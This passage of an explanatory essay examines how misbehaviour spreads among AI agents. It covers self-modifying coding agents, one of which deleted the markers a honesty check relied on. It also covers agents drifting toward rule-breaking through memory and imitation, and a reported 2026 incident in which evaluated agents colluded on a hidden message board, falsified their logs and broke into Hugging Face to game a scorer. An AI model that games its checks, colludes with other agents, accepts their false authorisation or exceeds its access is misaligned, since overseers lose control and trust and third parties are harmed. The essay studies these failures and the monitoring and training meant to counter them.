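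If the trained model produced false claims as often as the winning messages did, a slight preference for pitches with false claims would be enough to explain why false claims in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. A pitch with a false claim would have to beat one without about 57 per cent of the time (w ≈ 0.57).

The same calculation can explain only part of the rise in Qwen's false posts. Even if the audience preferred the false post every time, the share would rise from 1.66 to only 3.29 per cent, but it reached 4.79. The rest would have to come from what the model learned from the winners. For example, it may have learned that dramatic and specific details are popular, and then made some up.

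The rise in misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches is also hard to explain by the audience's choices alone. With the simpler method, the pitches won only 50.08 per cent of the time, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent. Some of this harm may therefore be a side effect of training a model on its own writing. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would show how large this effect is, as the random control did in Pilgrim and colleagues' market.

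### Agents that rewrite their own code

Yudkowsky wanted a self-improving AI to have strong guarantees about each change before making it. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would meet a similar standard by rewriting itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

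Their system begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that determines how the model uses tools and organises its work. The agent can rewrite the program, but the language model stays fixed. Each round of the process has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
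2. The parent studies records of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes an improvement.
3. It writes the improvement into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to existing software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements included better editing tools and ways of handling long texts. Zhang and colleagues found that the full system did better than a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and better than one that always built on the latest agent instead of using an archive.

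These are gains in ability, and coding scores do not measure whether an agent has become less honest. In a separate experiment that addressed this more directly, the team tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools that they had not used. An automatic check used special markers in the agents' logs to detect false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The check could no longer detect false claims, but the agent had not solved the problem.

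Selection and the language model's own choice of what to change together caused this. Random mutation would rarely alter the few lines of code that a check depends on, but a model that can read code may find and change them directly. The team's precautions included isolated computers, human oversight and a traceable record of every change. The record makes it possible to discover a trick like this afterwards, provided someone reads it.

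The archive is a further protection because it keeps older agents available, so the researchers can return to an honest ancestor after finding a cheat. In the replicator equation, by contrast, a type that scores slightly better eventually replaces the others. If two agents have the same score but one has twice as many offspring, the system picks that one as a parent about half as often, which slows the spread of any single line.

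The agents in this system could not change the archive or the rules for choosing parents. Some other systems have fewer restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of all of an agent's descendants to guide the search, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. Changing tools during a task leaves little time to test a change before the agent uses it.

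### Learning from experience and from one another

An agent can also change without anyone rewriting its program or retraining its model. Many agents keep notes on earlier tasks and consult them later, so two agents with identical model weights may act differently if their notes differ.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that agents became less safe as they accumulated memories and sometimes introduced security flaws when they made new tools or reused old ones. Even agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had these problems. For example, a customer-service agent that remembers getting high ratings after refunds might start offering refunds to customers who haven't asked for them. This would be ordinary learning rather than selection, because the habit can grow without any agent being copied more than another.

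*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes two ways an agent can develop a habit of breaking rules. It may break a rule, gain from it, and repeat what worked, or it may copy another agent that it has seen succeed. In experiments with both open and closed models, agents that at first followed their rules soon moved towards breaking them. Existing methods of using rewards to train models to behave well offered only limited protection.

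A hypothetical example shows how much imitation can speed up the spread of rule-breaking. Suppose that each of 100 agents has a 1 per cent chance per day of discovering that it benefits from breaking a rule, and that none goes back to obeying it. After 30 days, about 26 agents are breaking the rule. If another agent also copies each rule-breaker about every five days while most still obey, about 96 are breaking it after 30 days.

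The remedy depends on how the agent acquired the habit. Clearing an agent's memory would remove a habit it had learned by itself, unless training had also built the habit into the model. If other agents still had the habit, the cleared agent could soon pick it up again, so people would also have to clear the other agents' memories or stop the agents from communicating.

*Interactive Alignment* (2026) measured drift in simulated farms run by language models. In the main simulations, altruists and both unconditional kinds of enforcer began with a rule to send humans at least half of their beer, but they sent only about 6 per cent in the last 20 of the 100 rounds. These farms changed through rewriting as well as selection.

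### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. These included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were impossible. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a service they all used to install software.

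METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, so many detailed figures are approximate.

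The agents were trying to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most had already worked out the hidden string without solving the task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not perform this check, so the effort did not improve their scores.

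Selection among the agents during the test cannot explain what happened, because an evaluation does not retrain a model, joining the intrusion did not raise an agent's score, and neither report describes agents copying themselves. Training better explains how the tendency began. OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files and system settings became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training reinforced this behaviour. In Anthropic's earlier study, too, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in other ways.

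Unauthorised communication also increased during training. OpenAI believes it began as a side effect of teaching models to work in teams. On some tasks, the company lets an agent delegate work to other agents and exchange messages with them. The models then looked for ways to do the same on tasks they were supposed to do alone. If so, they behaved somewhat like the CoinRun agent, which kept running right after the coin had moved.

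OpenAI had also accidentally tested this explanation. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. Engineers wiped the message board when they rebuilt the overloaded software service in early July, but by 8 July new agents had set up another one. These agents could not have picked up the habit from the deleted messages, so their tendency to look for other agents must have come from elsewhere, most likely the model itself.

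### Whether ideas were being selected

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang suggests that selection did take place in the incident, but among ideas rather than agents. He uses Richard Dawkins's concept of a meme, an idea that spreads through a culture by being copied, as a gene spreads through a population. Agents with visible successes and access to the message board could persuade others to adopt their aims and methods. Chassang accepts that this differs from his farming game, where a successful farm gains whole copies of itself.

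The reports contain evidence for each of the three things selection needs. The ideas varied, with agents working on rival plans for fooling the scorer, such as replacing the software they had to attack, falsifying the records of their actions, or interfering with the scoring itself. Later agents adopted ideas from earlier ones. About ten hours after the board began, its founder gave a newcomer a file of its research, including the mistaken belief about the scorer. The newcomer built on this research and became one of the main organisers. A technique for falsifying records also spread, and METR found clear signs of its use in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

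Some ideas also spread more than others. One agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and another confirmed it. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 per cent of the messages and files on the board were about the intrusion.

But some agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and could have formed the mistaken belief about the scorer independently, without getting it from other agents. Plans also spread because an organiser assigned them. The newcomer sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it. A company's employees may all work on the same project for similar reasons, without any competition among ideas.

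So the reports are strong evidence that agents copied ideas, but only weak evidence that selection among ideas drove the incident. Stronger evidence would come from tracking individual ideas through the messages and comparing how often agents passed each one on after reading it. It would also have to show that the differences were due to the ideas rather than to who posted them or when.

If selection acts only on agents, a developer can stop it by controlling which ones get copied, as Müller and colleagues recommend. But ideas can spread through agents that never reproduce, and a post on a shared board can reach hundreds of them at once. Chassang compares this with bacteria that pass genes for antibiotic resistance directly to other bacteria, sometimes of a different species. He recommends tracking any files a misbehaving agent creates and keeping other agents away from them.

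### Cooperation against human instructions

The agents in the incident cooperated in the strict sense, because some accepted a loss so that others would gain. They volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but could reveal something useful to the group, and several crashed or ended their own runs in the process. METR concluded that the group achieved things that even long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have.

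The agents that helped often had little to lose, because recruiters looked for ones that had nearly used up their budget, or that had already seen the hidden string and thought the scorer would disqualify them for it. The information from one such agent might help hundreds of others. In the donation game, this corresponds to a very small cost c and a large benefit b, which makes cooperation easier under all five of Nowak's mechanisms.

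Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the intrusion, more than 90 per cent soon took part. They recognised that the intrusion was unethical and outside their task. METR attributes their decision to a belief that the group's research would be widely useful and a general inclination to help their "peers".

OpenAI reports that some agents left the board because they considered the intrusion wrong, while others objected to particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent paused because it realised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, treating this as authorisation even though the second had no right to give it.

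Most experiments on cooperation among AIs count only what agents do for one another, so an agent that left the board would look uncooperative. Suppose that 5 of every 100 requests for help come from agents that want to break a human rule. If a breeder awards one point for each act of help, an agent that always helps scores 100, and one that refuses the forbidden requests scores 95. Selection then favours the agent that helps break the rules. To reverse this, the breeder would have to detect the forbidden acts and deduct more than one point for each.

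### What OpenAI changed

An internal team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people handling the software service's problems in July did not know how significant this was. The company had also left out some of the protections it uses for its public products. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

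OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the system may do worse on future incidents because OpenAI improved it using what it learned from this one. The company now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It has also isolated its test computers more strongly and restricted their internet access.

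Monitoring worked well in these retrospective tests partly because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. METR found that they tried to falsify the records of their actions but did not try to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. An agent that expected someone to read its reasoning might write it differently, like the agents in a simulated world that help only when watched.

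OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification, or stopping safely. It is building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Chassang would go further and train agents to recognise misconduct by others, preserve the evidence and report it to humans. This resembles Brin's proposal to reward AIs that expose wrongdoing, and it would require agents to put their duty to people above their inclination to help one another.
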